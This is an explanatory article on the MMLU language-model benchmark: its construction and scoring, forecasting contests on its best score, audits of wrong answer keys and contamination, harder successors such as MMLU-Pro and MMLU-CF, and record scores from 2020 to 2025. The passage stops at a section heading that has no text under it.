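# The MMLU benchmark and forecasts of the best score on it

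## What MMLU is and how a forecast of its best score works

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each question has four options. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam, and for years afterwards developers reported an MMLU score with almost every new model.

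The test attracted forecasters because its best score was a single public number with a history, and anyone could look it up on an agreed date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and one of the test's authors, opened a contest with prize money for predicting the best score up to four years ahead. Other forecasting efforts followed, several of which used the same question wording.

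### Building the test

Earlier tests of language models had quickly become too easy. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before the top models passed the human score, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. Many of the newer tests measured common sense, which almost every child has. The models had been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly anyone was testing their knowledge of subjects like anatomy or contract law. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test of subjects that people have to study.

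Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, undergraduate courses, and questions written for readers of Oxford University Press books. Several subjects appear at more than one level. For example, the high school psychology questions resemble those on an Advanced Placement exam, while the professional psychology questions draw on practice material for the licensing exam. The subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM, and other subjects such as medicine, accounting and marketing. One question asks about the penalty for underpaying estimated taxes, another asks which position John Rawls thought people behind his veil of ignorance would be least likely to adopt, and another asks how many basketball teams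 30 players can form. Later audits found that some of the questions are flawed.

The students gathered 15,908 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five per subject as a development set, for use as worked examples, and 1,540 as a validation set for choosing settings. The score is computed on the remaining 14,079, which form the test set. These parts add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people.

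Unlike most earlier benchmarks, MMLU has no large training set of questions similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that people do not learn law by practising on such questions. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, while a legal encyclopedia ran to 164 volumes, and they thought it implausible that anyone could learn the law from the practice questions alone. They assumed instead that a model had learned what it needed during pretraining, when it is trained on general text, and they tested it with either no examples or a handful.

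### From prompt to score

The usual format is five-shot: the five development questions for a subject, with their answers, stand in front of the question that counts. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the documentation for a version of the test in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation code, includes a full anatomy example. Abridged, put back into the original paper's single-text layout, and with its last question translated from French, it looks like this:

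```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.

[four solved anatomy questions]

Which body cavity holds the pituitary gland?
(A) Abdominal  (B) Cranial  (C) Pleural  (D) Spinal
Answer: B

Which structure lies at the neck of the bladder and surrounds the urethra?
(A) Epididymis  (B) Prostate  (C) Scrotum  (D) Seminal vesicles
Answer:
```

The text ends with "Answer:" and the model has to continue it. Five examples teach the model very little anatomy and mostly show it that a single letter should come next. Even that helps, since the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored about 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with five.

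There are two main ways to determine a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the highest as the answer. This method is lenient because a model can get the point even when some other token is more probable than all four letters. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model gives B a probability of 11%, the other letters less, and an irrelevant word 30%. The model would probably write the irrelevant word if it were generating text freely, but this method marks it correct. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the model's most likely next word is "Zygote".

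The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then search the text for a letter. A reply of "Zygote", with no letter, now scores nothing. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, adopted this method for Stanford's public leaderboard because many commercial models, including Claude 3, no longer gave access to token probabilities. Models trained for conversation often reply in full sentences, as Claude 3 did until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter. In a trial by Inspect Evals on 200 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 84% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. Gemini's score does not measure its knowledge, because it talked through each problem and the scoring program marked every reply wrong.

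A third method compares the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face found that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% with this method and about 64% with each of the other two.

The results for 57 subjects then have to become one number. Hendrycks and colleagues report an "average weighted accuracy", computed across all the questions, so that a subject with more questions counts for more. With *n* for the number of questions in a subject and *a* for the share answered correctly, the score is

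score = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n₅₇a₅₇) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅₇)

which is the same as the share of all test questions that the model got right. The other option is a plain mean of the 57 subject scores, and the two can differ. If a model gets 50% on a subject with 500 questions and 80% on one with 100, the weighted score is 55% and the plain mean 65%. Across 57 subjects the gap is usually far smaller, but it can still puzzle anyone who tries to reproduce a published figure. On Hugging Face's forum, ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, reported that a plain mean of the subject scores did not give the number on the site's leaderboard.

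### What counts as a good score

Blind guessing gets 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, got 34.5%, which reflects how specialised the questions are.

The expert score of 89.8% is a rougher estimate than the decimal suggests, because no panel of experts sat the exam. For the subjects built from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they call an educated guess, and then they combined the results. The figure therefore describes an imaginary team with a very strong candidate in each of the 57 subjects. A single person would need exceptional ability to score 90% across all of them.

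GPT-3's 43.9% was well above chance but less than halfway to that level. The three smaller versions of the model, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), all scored within about a point of 25%, so the whole gain appeared between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model's scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine than on elementary mathematics.

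Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure how well models learn and apply knowledge from pretraining, and to expose their blind spots in each subject. They made it multiple choice because there was no standard way to grade free-form writing. They hoped the test would be an "enduring and informative goalpost", and they doubted that larger models alone would reach it. Estimates at the time suggested that a model ten times larger needed about five times more data, and there is little text about the more esoteric subjects. When they gave a small model extra pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, its score on professional law rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%. In 2020, even they did not know how quickly the best score would rise.

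### The rules of a forecasting question

A forecasting question needs resolution rules, written in advance, that define what counts as the answer, because nobody can settle a question as vague as "How good will AI be at exams by 2024?" Steinhardt commissioned his forecasts through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, uses the same rules ("SOTA" stands for state of the art, the best result so far). The answer for each year is the highest MMLU score achieved by any eligible model by 30 June. A model is eligible if nobody has specifically trained it on MMLU data. The developer need not release the model, but the score has to appear in a published paper or through an official channel of an industry laboratory, such as its research blog. Doubtful cases are resolved using a leaderboard.

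The best MMLU score to date cannot fall. If it is 60% today, a sensible forecast for next June puts no probability on a best score below 60%. A single outstanding model is enough to raise the record, even if no other model improves.

The rules also don't specify a prompting method, so the record need not be a five-shot score. In 2020, UnifiedQA, a smaller model that its developers had trained on other collections of questions, scored 48.9% without further training, beating GPT-3's five-shot score of 43.9%. Its training included no MMLU data, so it would have been eligible under the later rules. GPT-2 would not have been, because Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on MMLU's development and validation questions before testing it. Its score of 32.4% is nevertheless listed in the same column as the few-shot scores on the leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept with the test's code. This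 is apparently the leaderboard that the rules use to determine the best score.

Google reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that has the model write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers and also checks how certain the model is. Mai and Liang point out that the same model scored 83.7% with ordinary five-shot prompting. GPT-4's reported five-shot score was 86.4%, so GPT-4 was ahead on a like-for-like comparison, but Gemini Ultra was ahead by more than three points under the forecasting question's rules. Someone who had predicted the models' progress perfectly but considered only five-shot scores would have made too low a forecast.

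The rules also accept a developer's own report without an independent rerun. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) rightly describes the outcome as the highest "credibly claimed" accuracy. Mai and Liang got 82.4% when they ran a version of GPT-4 themselves, with the same simple prompts they used for most models.

In some questions, forecasters predict when AI will reach a given achievement. One example is Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), which opened in September of that year. The crowd's median date is 5 January 2026, with a quarter of the probability on dates up to the end of 2024 and another quarter on dates after 26 May 2027. Most of the evidence on MMLU forecasts, however, comes from questions about the score on a fixed day.

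### Medians, intervals and calibration

A forecast in these contests is a probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible score is. Two summaries of it come up constantly. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A forecast interval is a range with a stated probability of holding the result. For one of the yearly questions, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* lists a crowd median of 86.61%, with a quarter of the probability below 85.59% and a quarter above 87.92%. The range between those two figures is a 50% interval. The question resolved at 86.4%, inside it and close to the median. (A range this narrow is no great feat late in a question's life, when the current record is public and only a new one could change the answer.)

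A forecast should be judged by how much probability it gave to the actual result, not only by how far its median was from that result. Hypermind's forecasters gave a median of 57.1% for June 2022, and the result was 67.5%. A ten-point miss would have been forgivable if they had expressed great uncertainty. But in *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) plotted the result against their full distribution and showed that it fell far out in the tail, where they had put almost no probability.

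A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Researchers also test the calibration of language models. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points.

An invented example shows how calibration and scoring fit together. Two forecasters face a question on which the current record is 60%. Both have a median of 70%, but A gives a 90% interval from 61% to 79% and B gives one from 68% to 72%. The penalty for each is the width of the interval in points, plus 20 for every point by which the result falls outside it. If the result is 71%, A pays 18 and B only 4, so B's precision is rewarded. If the result is 75%, A still pays 18, while B pays 4 plus 3 × 20, or 64. Now let them answer twenty questions of this kind with intervals of the same widths:

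| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each 90% interval | 18 points | 4 points |
| Intervals that held the result | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average miss when outside | 2 points | 3 points |
| Average penalty per question | 22 | 34 |

A's intervals held the result 90% of the time, as advertised. B claimed 90% and managed 50%, and is badly overconfident.

This penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Raising the top of the interval by one point adds one point to the penalty for certain, but removes 20 if the result lies above the new top. The change therefore lowers the expected penalty if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same holds at the bottom. The interval with the lowest expected penalty leaves a 5% chance on each side, so it is the forecaster's honest 90% interval. According to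 Steinhardt, Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule for this reason, though not necessarily by this one. The prize pool for the MMLU question was $5,000, spread over the four years.

Calibration is hard to establish on MMLU alone. Steinhardt's contest produced one result each June from 2022 to 2025, and four results cannot show whether a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result nine times in ten. They can still reveal a serious mistake. If a forecaster gave a total probability of 1% to all scores above some level and the result lands there, either something rare happened or the distribution was too narrow. If the same thing happens the next year, bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

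## What an MMLU score measures: audits of the questions and the scoring

Some of the answers in MMLU's answer key are wrong, the wording of the prompt can change the score by several points, and some models were probably trained on some of the questions. Each problem affects forecasts differently, so it helps to know how large each one is.

### Errors in the questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough check of the test. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects, to create a dataset called MMLU-Redux. They searched for the original source of each question and compared the answer given there with MMLU's key. Where they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on official websites.

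"Are We Done with MMLU?" sorts the flaws into five types. Some questions are unclear or lack information, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. Others have garbled options, often because a program split one option into two when it copied the text. Some have no correct option, and some have several, such as a formal logic question whose key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing. The fifth type is a sound question with the wrong option marked as correct in the key.

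Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed, weighting each subject by its size. (Their text also mentions "more than 9%", but that doesn't match their table, in which 5.9% of the 5,700 reviewed questions are flawed.) Virology has the highest share of flawed questions, at 57%, followed by logical fallacies at 26%, college chemistry at 25%, professional law at 18% and human sexuality at 17%. The reviewers found no flaws in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

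Errors in professional law affect the overall score more than errors in virology, which get the most attention. Law has 1,534 of the 14,042 questions in the copy that Gema and colleagues used, which has 37 fewer questions than the test set Hendrycks and colleagues described. At an error rate of 18%, law contributes about 276 flawed questions, or 2.0 percentage points of the overall 6.49% error rate. Virology contributes about 95. The law error rate comes from a sample of 100 questions, which is the main reason the overall estimate has a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

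Deciding whether a question has an error also takes some judgement. Three reviewers independently checked five of the worst subjects, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

A second count gave a similar result. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of the test, starting with 13,937 MMLU questions. They removed the easiest and had experts review the remaining 8,051. The experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions that were unusable for other reasons, together 5.3% of the original 13,937. The true share is probably higher, since nobody reviewed the easy questions.

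Reviewing questions by hand is slow, and several audits from 2026 try to automate it. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) derives warning signs from the probabilities that models give to the answer options. Of 373 MMLU questions that also appear in MMLU-Redux, 9 were flawed, and the warning signs caught between two and four of them. The signs can help decide which questions a person should check first, but they can't replace human review.

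Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, had more success on seven other benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They modelled the probability that a model matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. On a sound question d is close to 1, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and the data fit d = 0 better than d = 1. Land and Bikel ranked the questions by how much better, and 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The judge was mostly GPT-5.4 and not a panel of experts, so that precision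 is itself an estimate. They also found that mistakes in MMLU-Pro's answer key had passed unchanged into later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

Versions of MMLU in other languages have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the developers of an Arabic-language model audited a version of MMLU in five Arabic dialects and removed 935 of 15,675 items, or 6.0%. They removed nearly half of these because of a problem with the answer key. The rate is close to that of the English test, though translation can remove some errors and add others.

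### The effective ceiling

These errors limit how well even a perfect test-taker can do. Suppose a share e of the questions has a bad key, and a perfect test-taker happens to match a bad key with probability m. The test-taker gets all of the good questions, a share of 1 − e, plus em from the bad ones. The expected score is

(1 − e) + em = 1 − e(1 − m)

With e = 6.49%, the ceiling is 93.5% if m is 0 and 96.8% if m is 0.5. The value of m depends on the type of flaw. Someone who knows the subject will never match a key that is wrong, but has an even chance of matching the key if two options are correct. The shares in this table come from Gema and colleagues, and the values of m are assumptions.

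| Flaw | Share of questions | Assumed m | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 0 | 1.4 |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All flaws | 6.49% | 0.37 | 4.1 |

This puts the ceiling at about 96%. The value of m for unclear questions is the least certain, because many of them may still have an obvious answer. If it is 0.75, the ceiling rises to 96.6%.

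The virology results allow a rough check of the table's assumptions. GPT-4o scored 60% on the whole subject and 91% on the questions without flaws, which make up 43% of it, so it must have matched the answer key on about 37% of the flawed questions. The table's assumptions would give only 19% for virology, where most of the flaws are wrong keys. Perhaps the unclear questions are easier to answer than they look, or GPT-4o had learned some of the wrong keys.

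A model that has memorised the answer key can score above the ceiling, which applies only to answering from knowledge. A score of 99% would therefore be a reason to suspect that the training data contained the test answers.

### Scoring code, answer order and prompt wording

After users noticed in 2023 that LLaMA 65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, Hugging Face ran eight models through three evaluation programs. The leaderboard's program, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, gave strong models lower scores than the original MMLU code did and weak models higher ones. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, rose from 26% to 33%. The ranking also changed. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 64% to 56% with the original code but lost by 49% to 53% with the leaderboard's. Hugging Face then adopted an updated program that matches the original method.

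Differences that large should be rare now that evaluators know about them. Smaller ones remain, and one comes from the order of the answer options. A model may favor a particular letter, or it may have learned that the answer to a certain question is C. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) describes a test that keeps the letters A to D in place and shuffles the answer texts among them. Each question has 24 possible orders, and the experiment used two chosen at random. Reordering would not affect a person who knows the answer, but as the title says, it can lower a model's accuracy.

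A model's MMLU score depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested a range of models with 24 reasonable prompts. The gap between a model's best and worst MMLU scores was generally 4 to 5 points, and reached 10.98 in one case. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was usually around 2 points and never more than 3.74. They suggest that MMLU is less stable because its questions have only three wrong options, which makes it easier for a model to reach the right letter by a shortcut.

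The prompt and the order of the answer options can also distort a comparison between two models if each developer chooses the settings that suit its own model. This is why Mai and Liang publish every prompt and reply on their leaderboard. But the rules of the forecasting questions let developers choose the settings.

### Questions that models have seen before

MMLU's questions came from public websites, and the test has been online since 2020, so a model's training data probably includes some test questions or answers. It is hard to say how many points this contamination adds to the model's score.

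One way to check whether a model saw MMLU questions in training is to search its training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) shows one MMLU question that appears almost word for word, with its answer, in the training data for Meta's Llama models. Another appears without its options or answer, which helps a model less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the overlap between MMLU and GPT-4's pretraining data at about 0.6%. Even if GPT-4 would otherwise have missed all of those questions, the overlap could have added only about 0.6 points to its score of 86.4%. However, a search for copied text can miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually don't have access to the training data.

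They can instead test the model, for example by hiding a wrong option, telling the model which option is correct, and asking it to fill in the missing text. Knowledge of the subject shouldn't help much, because many wrong options are possible, so an exact match suggests that the model remembers the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies this test to six models on 513 MMLU questions, and adds a second task, supplying a missing word from the question. It counts a question as contaminated if the model reproduces at least half of the hidden option. This criterion is generous, because a model that had never seen the question could guess most of "decrease in supply" from the visible options "increase in supply" and "decrease in demand".

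*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether models can guess a hidden answer option, using only short options and counting only exact matches. All three models tested guessed correctly more often on existing benchmarks, including the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro, than on newly written questions. This is decent evidence of memorisation, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, and a model that writes similarly might produce the same ones without having seen them.

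In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues thought this might be another sign that models had memorised the answer key. But most of the flawed questions in those subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in formal logic) have several correct answers, so a model can choose the one in the key without having seen the key.

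Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *MMLU-CF* and built a new test. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites and narrowed them down to 20,000. They published half and kept the other half secret. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained it on those questions. They also rephrased the questions, shuffled the options, and in about half of the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

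GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret half of MMLU-CF. The 14.6-point difference may not be due to contamination alone. Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of each alteration separately.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| MMLU-CF before alteration | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Rephrased | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
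| Rephrased and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| All three alterations | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

Rephrasing and shuffling leave the difficulty roughly unchanged, so they should mainly lower the score of a model that relies on memory. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. The third alteration lowered it by 4.5 points, but it makes a question harder for anyone, since the test-taker has to rule out every other option. The switch to new questions caused the largest drop, 8.2 points. Zhao and colleagues chose harder questions because GPT-4o had rated almost a third of MMLU below 4 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9. Nobody can tell how much of the 8.2 points is due to the added difficulty and how much to GPT-4o having memorized MMLU questions.

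Altering MMLU's own questions in the same three ways lowered GPT-4o's score more than altering the new questions had, which suggests some leakage. On this evidence, contamination plausibly adds a few points to a typical score, though it could add much more for a particular model. The new test has errors too. Three language models checked its questions, but one published sample asks for the advantages of electron beam welding and gives "Welds are clean" as the answer when "All of these" is an option.

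### A harder version, and what it shows about knowledge and reasoning

By 2024, strong models scored so close together on MMLU that the benchmark could hardly distinguish them. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites this and signs of contamination as reasons for Hugging Face's launch of a new leaderboard. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to distinguish models better. They gave the MMLU questions to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added problems from university-level science and mathematics collections, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options so that each question had ten options. Reviewers deleted any "wrong" option that was actually right, so 17% of the 12,032 final questions have fewer than ten.

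Scores fell by 16 to 33 points. GPT-4o went from 88.7% to 72.6%, GPT-4 Turbo from 86.5% to 63.7%, and Gemma 7B from 62.4% to 33.7%. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 2 points to 9.

Fewer lucky guesses explain little of this drop for a strong model. If GPT-4o knows a share k of the MMLU answers and guesses blindly on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.887, so k is about 0.85. With ten options, the same knowledge would give a score of 0.85 + 0.15/10, or roughly 86.5%, which is about 2 points lower. The other 14 points have to come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

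Wang and colleagues argue that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while MMLU-Pro also tests reasoning. Their main evidence is what happens when models write out a chain of thought before answering. On MMLU-Pro this raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 15.3. On MMLU it raised GPT-4o's by 1.5, left GPT-4 Turbo's almost unchanged and lowered those of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by nearly 4. (The paper's introduction says that a chain of thought hurts performance on MMLU, which is true of only some of the models.)

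Limited room to improve on MMLU does not fully explain why GPT-4o gained less there than on MMLU-Pro. It eliminated 12% of the mistakes on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, and allowing for MMLU's ceiling of 96% raises the first figure only to about 17%. The claim is therefore right for the test as a whole, but not for every subject, since 57% of the history questions were easy for the small models, compared with only 16% of the mathematics questions.

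A high MMLU score is weaker evidence of expert competence in a language model than in a person. Many of the questions resemble those in licensing exams. People who pass a medical licensing exam can usually do more than the exam tests, because they have also spent years on wards and in laboratories, whereas a model can learn the facts without that experience. Experts also rarely get to choose from four options in their work, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice test of any length captures less than open-ended answers would. Gema and colleagues add that the law and accounting questions depend on American rules but don't state this, and that some answers will go out of date.

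The law questions also show how much easy questions can raise a score. GPT-4o got 72% on MMLU's professional law questions in the results that Gema and colleagues used, but 51% on law in MMLU-Pro, where every law question comes from MMLU. Wang and colleagues had removed 35% of the law questions as too easy. If GPT-4o had answered all of those correctly, removing them would by itself cut its score from 72% to about 57%.

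### Do the rankings survive?

A common reply to these criticisms is that the flaws affect every model, so the better model still scores higher. The evidence mostly supports this. MMLU-CF uses new questions, new wording and a secret test set, yet it ranks models in nearly the same order as MMLU. Among the 38 models for which Zhao and colleagues give comparable scores on both tests, the rank correlation is about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

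Gema and colleagues take the opposite view, because counting only the sound questions in the five worst subjects changed how the models ranked. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology. But only 43 virology questions were sound, four models tied for first place at 93%, and the next group was one question behind. Flawed questions can't explain another of their examples, in which GPT-4 supposedly fell from 91% on all of the human sexuality questions to 43% on the sound ones. A score of 91% on the subject's 131 questions means about 12 mistakes, so even if all of them were on the 83 sound questions, GPT-4 would have got 85% of those right. The 43% probably comes from an error in scoring its replies.

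However, the correlation of 0.97 covers models scoring from 38% to 88%, and a ranking over such a wide range is hard to change. The order is less reliable near the top. Qwen2.5 72B scored below GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU but above both on MMLU-CF. A forecast of the best score also needs the score itself to be right, and a flaw that lowers every model's score by four points changes the best score without changing the ranking.

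### What this means for a forecast to the nearest point

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, a model that would get 90% of the pool right has a standard error on the test of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,079) ≈ 0.0025

or about 0.25 points, and 95% of such samples would put it between 89.5% and 90.5%. A difference of a few tenths between two models therefore says little about which of them knows more. The forecaster has a slightly different problem, because the questions never change and the contest settles on whatever score the developer reports. Sampling error does not make that number uncertain, but the choice of prompt does.

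One point on MMLU is about 141 questions, and a model usually scores four to five points higher with a good prompt than with a bad one. Strong models may be less sensitive to the prompt than the average model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but Gemini Ultra's two published scores differ by more than six points. Developers also have a strong incentive to report their best result, which pushes the record up. Even a forecaster who is sure how good next year's models will be should allow a couple of points either way for the method of testing.

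The wrong answer keys are the same every year, so a forecast based on past scores already accounts for most of their effect. They matter more near the top, where a record of 90% leaves about six points of room below the ceiling they create, instead of ten. A trend line extended towards 100% will overshoot, and a forecast that gives much probability to scores above 97% depends partly on some model having learned the wrong answers.

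## The record of best scores from 2020 to 2026

The best MMLU score rose from 48.9% in 2020 to 93.4% in 2025. More than half of that gain came in the fifteen months between December 2021 and March 2023.

The two DeepMind scores in the table below come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla and compared it with an older model, Gopher. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports a score above 90%. The most recent scores come from *simple-evals*, a table of results that OpenAI published with its testing code, and *Open models*, an OpenAI product page. The dates in the table are when the score or the model came out.

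| Date | Model and developer | Five-shot | Other method | Prompting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 43.9% | – | five examples | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Sep 2020 | UnifiedQA, Allen Institute for AI | – | 48.9% | no examples, earlier training on other question sets | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 60.0% | – | five examples | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
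| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla, DeepMind | 67.5% | – | five examples | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| Oct 2022 | Flan-PaLM, Google | 75.2% | – | five examples | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 86.4% | – | five examples | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra, Google | 83.7% | 90.04% | 32 chains of thought with a vote | Google |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview, OpenAI | – | 90.8% | chain of thought, no examples | *simple-evals* |
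| Dec 2024 | o1, OpenAI | – | 91.8% | chain of thought, no examples | *simple-evals* |
| Apr 2025 | o3, OpenAI | – | 93.3% | chain of thought, no examples | *simple-evals* |
| Aug 2025 | o3, OpenAI | – | 93.4% | not stated | OpenAI, product page |

Chinchilla's score is 67.6% in its paper's results table, but the forecasting contest was resolved at 67.5%. Flan-PaLM's score is second-hand, and the label "five-shot" doesn't specify whether the examples included written reasoning. The leaderboard kept with the test's code also lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 at 53.9%. This record omits that model because its fine-tuning may have included MMLU questions, as GPT-2's did.

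The table may also be missing one or two record scores from 2024. *simple-evals* lists no model from another developer above 88.6%, but it marks the prompts for those models as unknown, and for Gemini Ultra it gives only the five-shot score of 83.7%. Other developers may likewise have published higher scores with other prompts.

### What raised the scores

Larger models usually score higher. Only the largest version of GPT-3 scored above chance, but scores in Google's first Gemini family rose with each increase in size. With five-shot prompting, Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) scored 45.9%, Nano-2 (3.25 billion) 55.8%, Pro 71.8% and Ultra 83.7%. Google gives no parameter counts for Pro or Ultra.

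But size alone can't explain the scores, because Nano-1 beat GPT-3 with about a hundredth of its parameters. Google trained the Nano models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. It also trained its smaller models on far more text than their size would normally call for.

The best evidence on training data comes from Chinchilla. DeepMind gave it the same training compute as Gopher but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on about four times as much text. The compute needed to train a model is roughly

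compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, so the same amount of computation was enough for only about 350 billion tokens, a little over one per parameter.

Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, worse in four and the same in two. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, although DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the mix of training text and, slightly, the tokenizer. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which makes it more likely that its training data included some of the test questions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* treats such leakage as less of a concern for MMLU than for tests of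 text prediction, but doesn't measure it.

The paper found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. A model ten times larger needs about ten times as much text, which is twice the estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues relied on in 2020. Google later used this approach to decide how much text to train its largest Gemini models on.

Further training on questions and instructions helps too. UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9%, while the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0%. Even the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%. The two families build on different base models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison is between the fine-tuned GPT-3 on the leaderboard and the same model given five examples. The fine-tuned version scored ten points more, though some of that gain may come from training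 on MMLU itself.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, is the usual explanation for Flan-PaLM's record score of 75.2%. That is 4.5 points higher than U-PaLM, another variant of Google's PaLM model. But this gap is weak evidence for the size of instruction tuning's effect, because the two variants also differ in other ways and Google may have prompted them differently.

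The step to GPT-4 was the largest, at 11.2 points, and it is the hardest to explain. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI ran MMLU on the base model, before any training on human feedback, which therefore can't have produced the gain. Greater scale is a plausible explanation, but better data could have contributed a lot.

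A little well-chosen training data can raise a benchmark score by several points. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After a hundred additional training steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's training set, it scored 96.0%, even with fewer examples in the prompt. There is no sign that OpenAI did anything similar for MMLU, but nobody outside the company can say how much of GPT-4's gain came from scale.

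### How Gemini Ultra passed 90%

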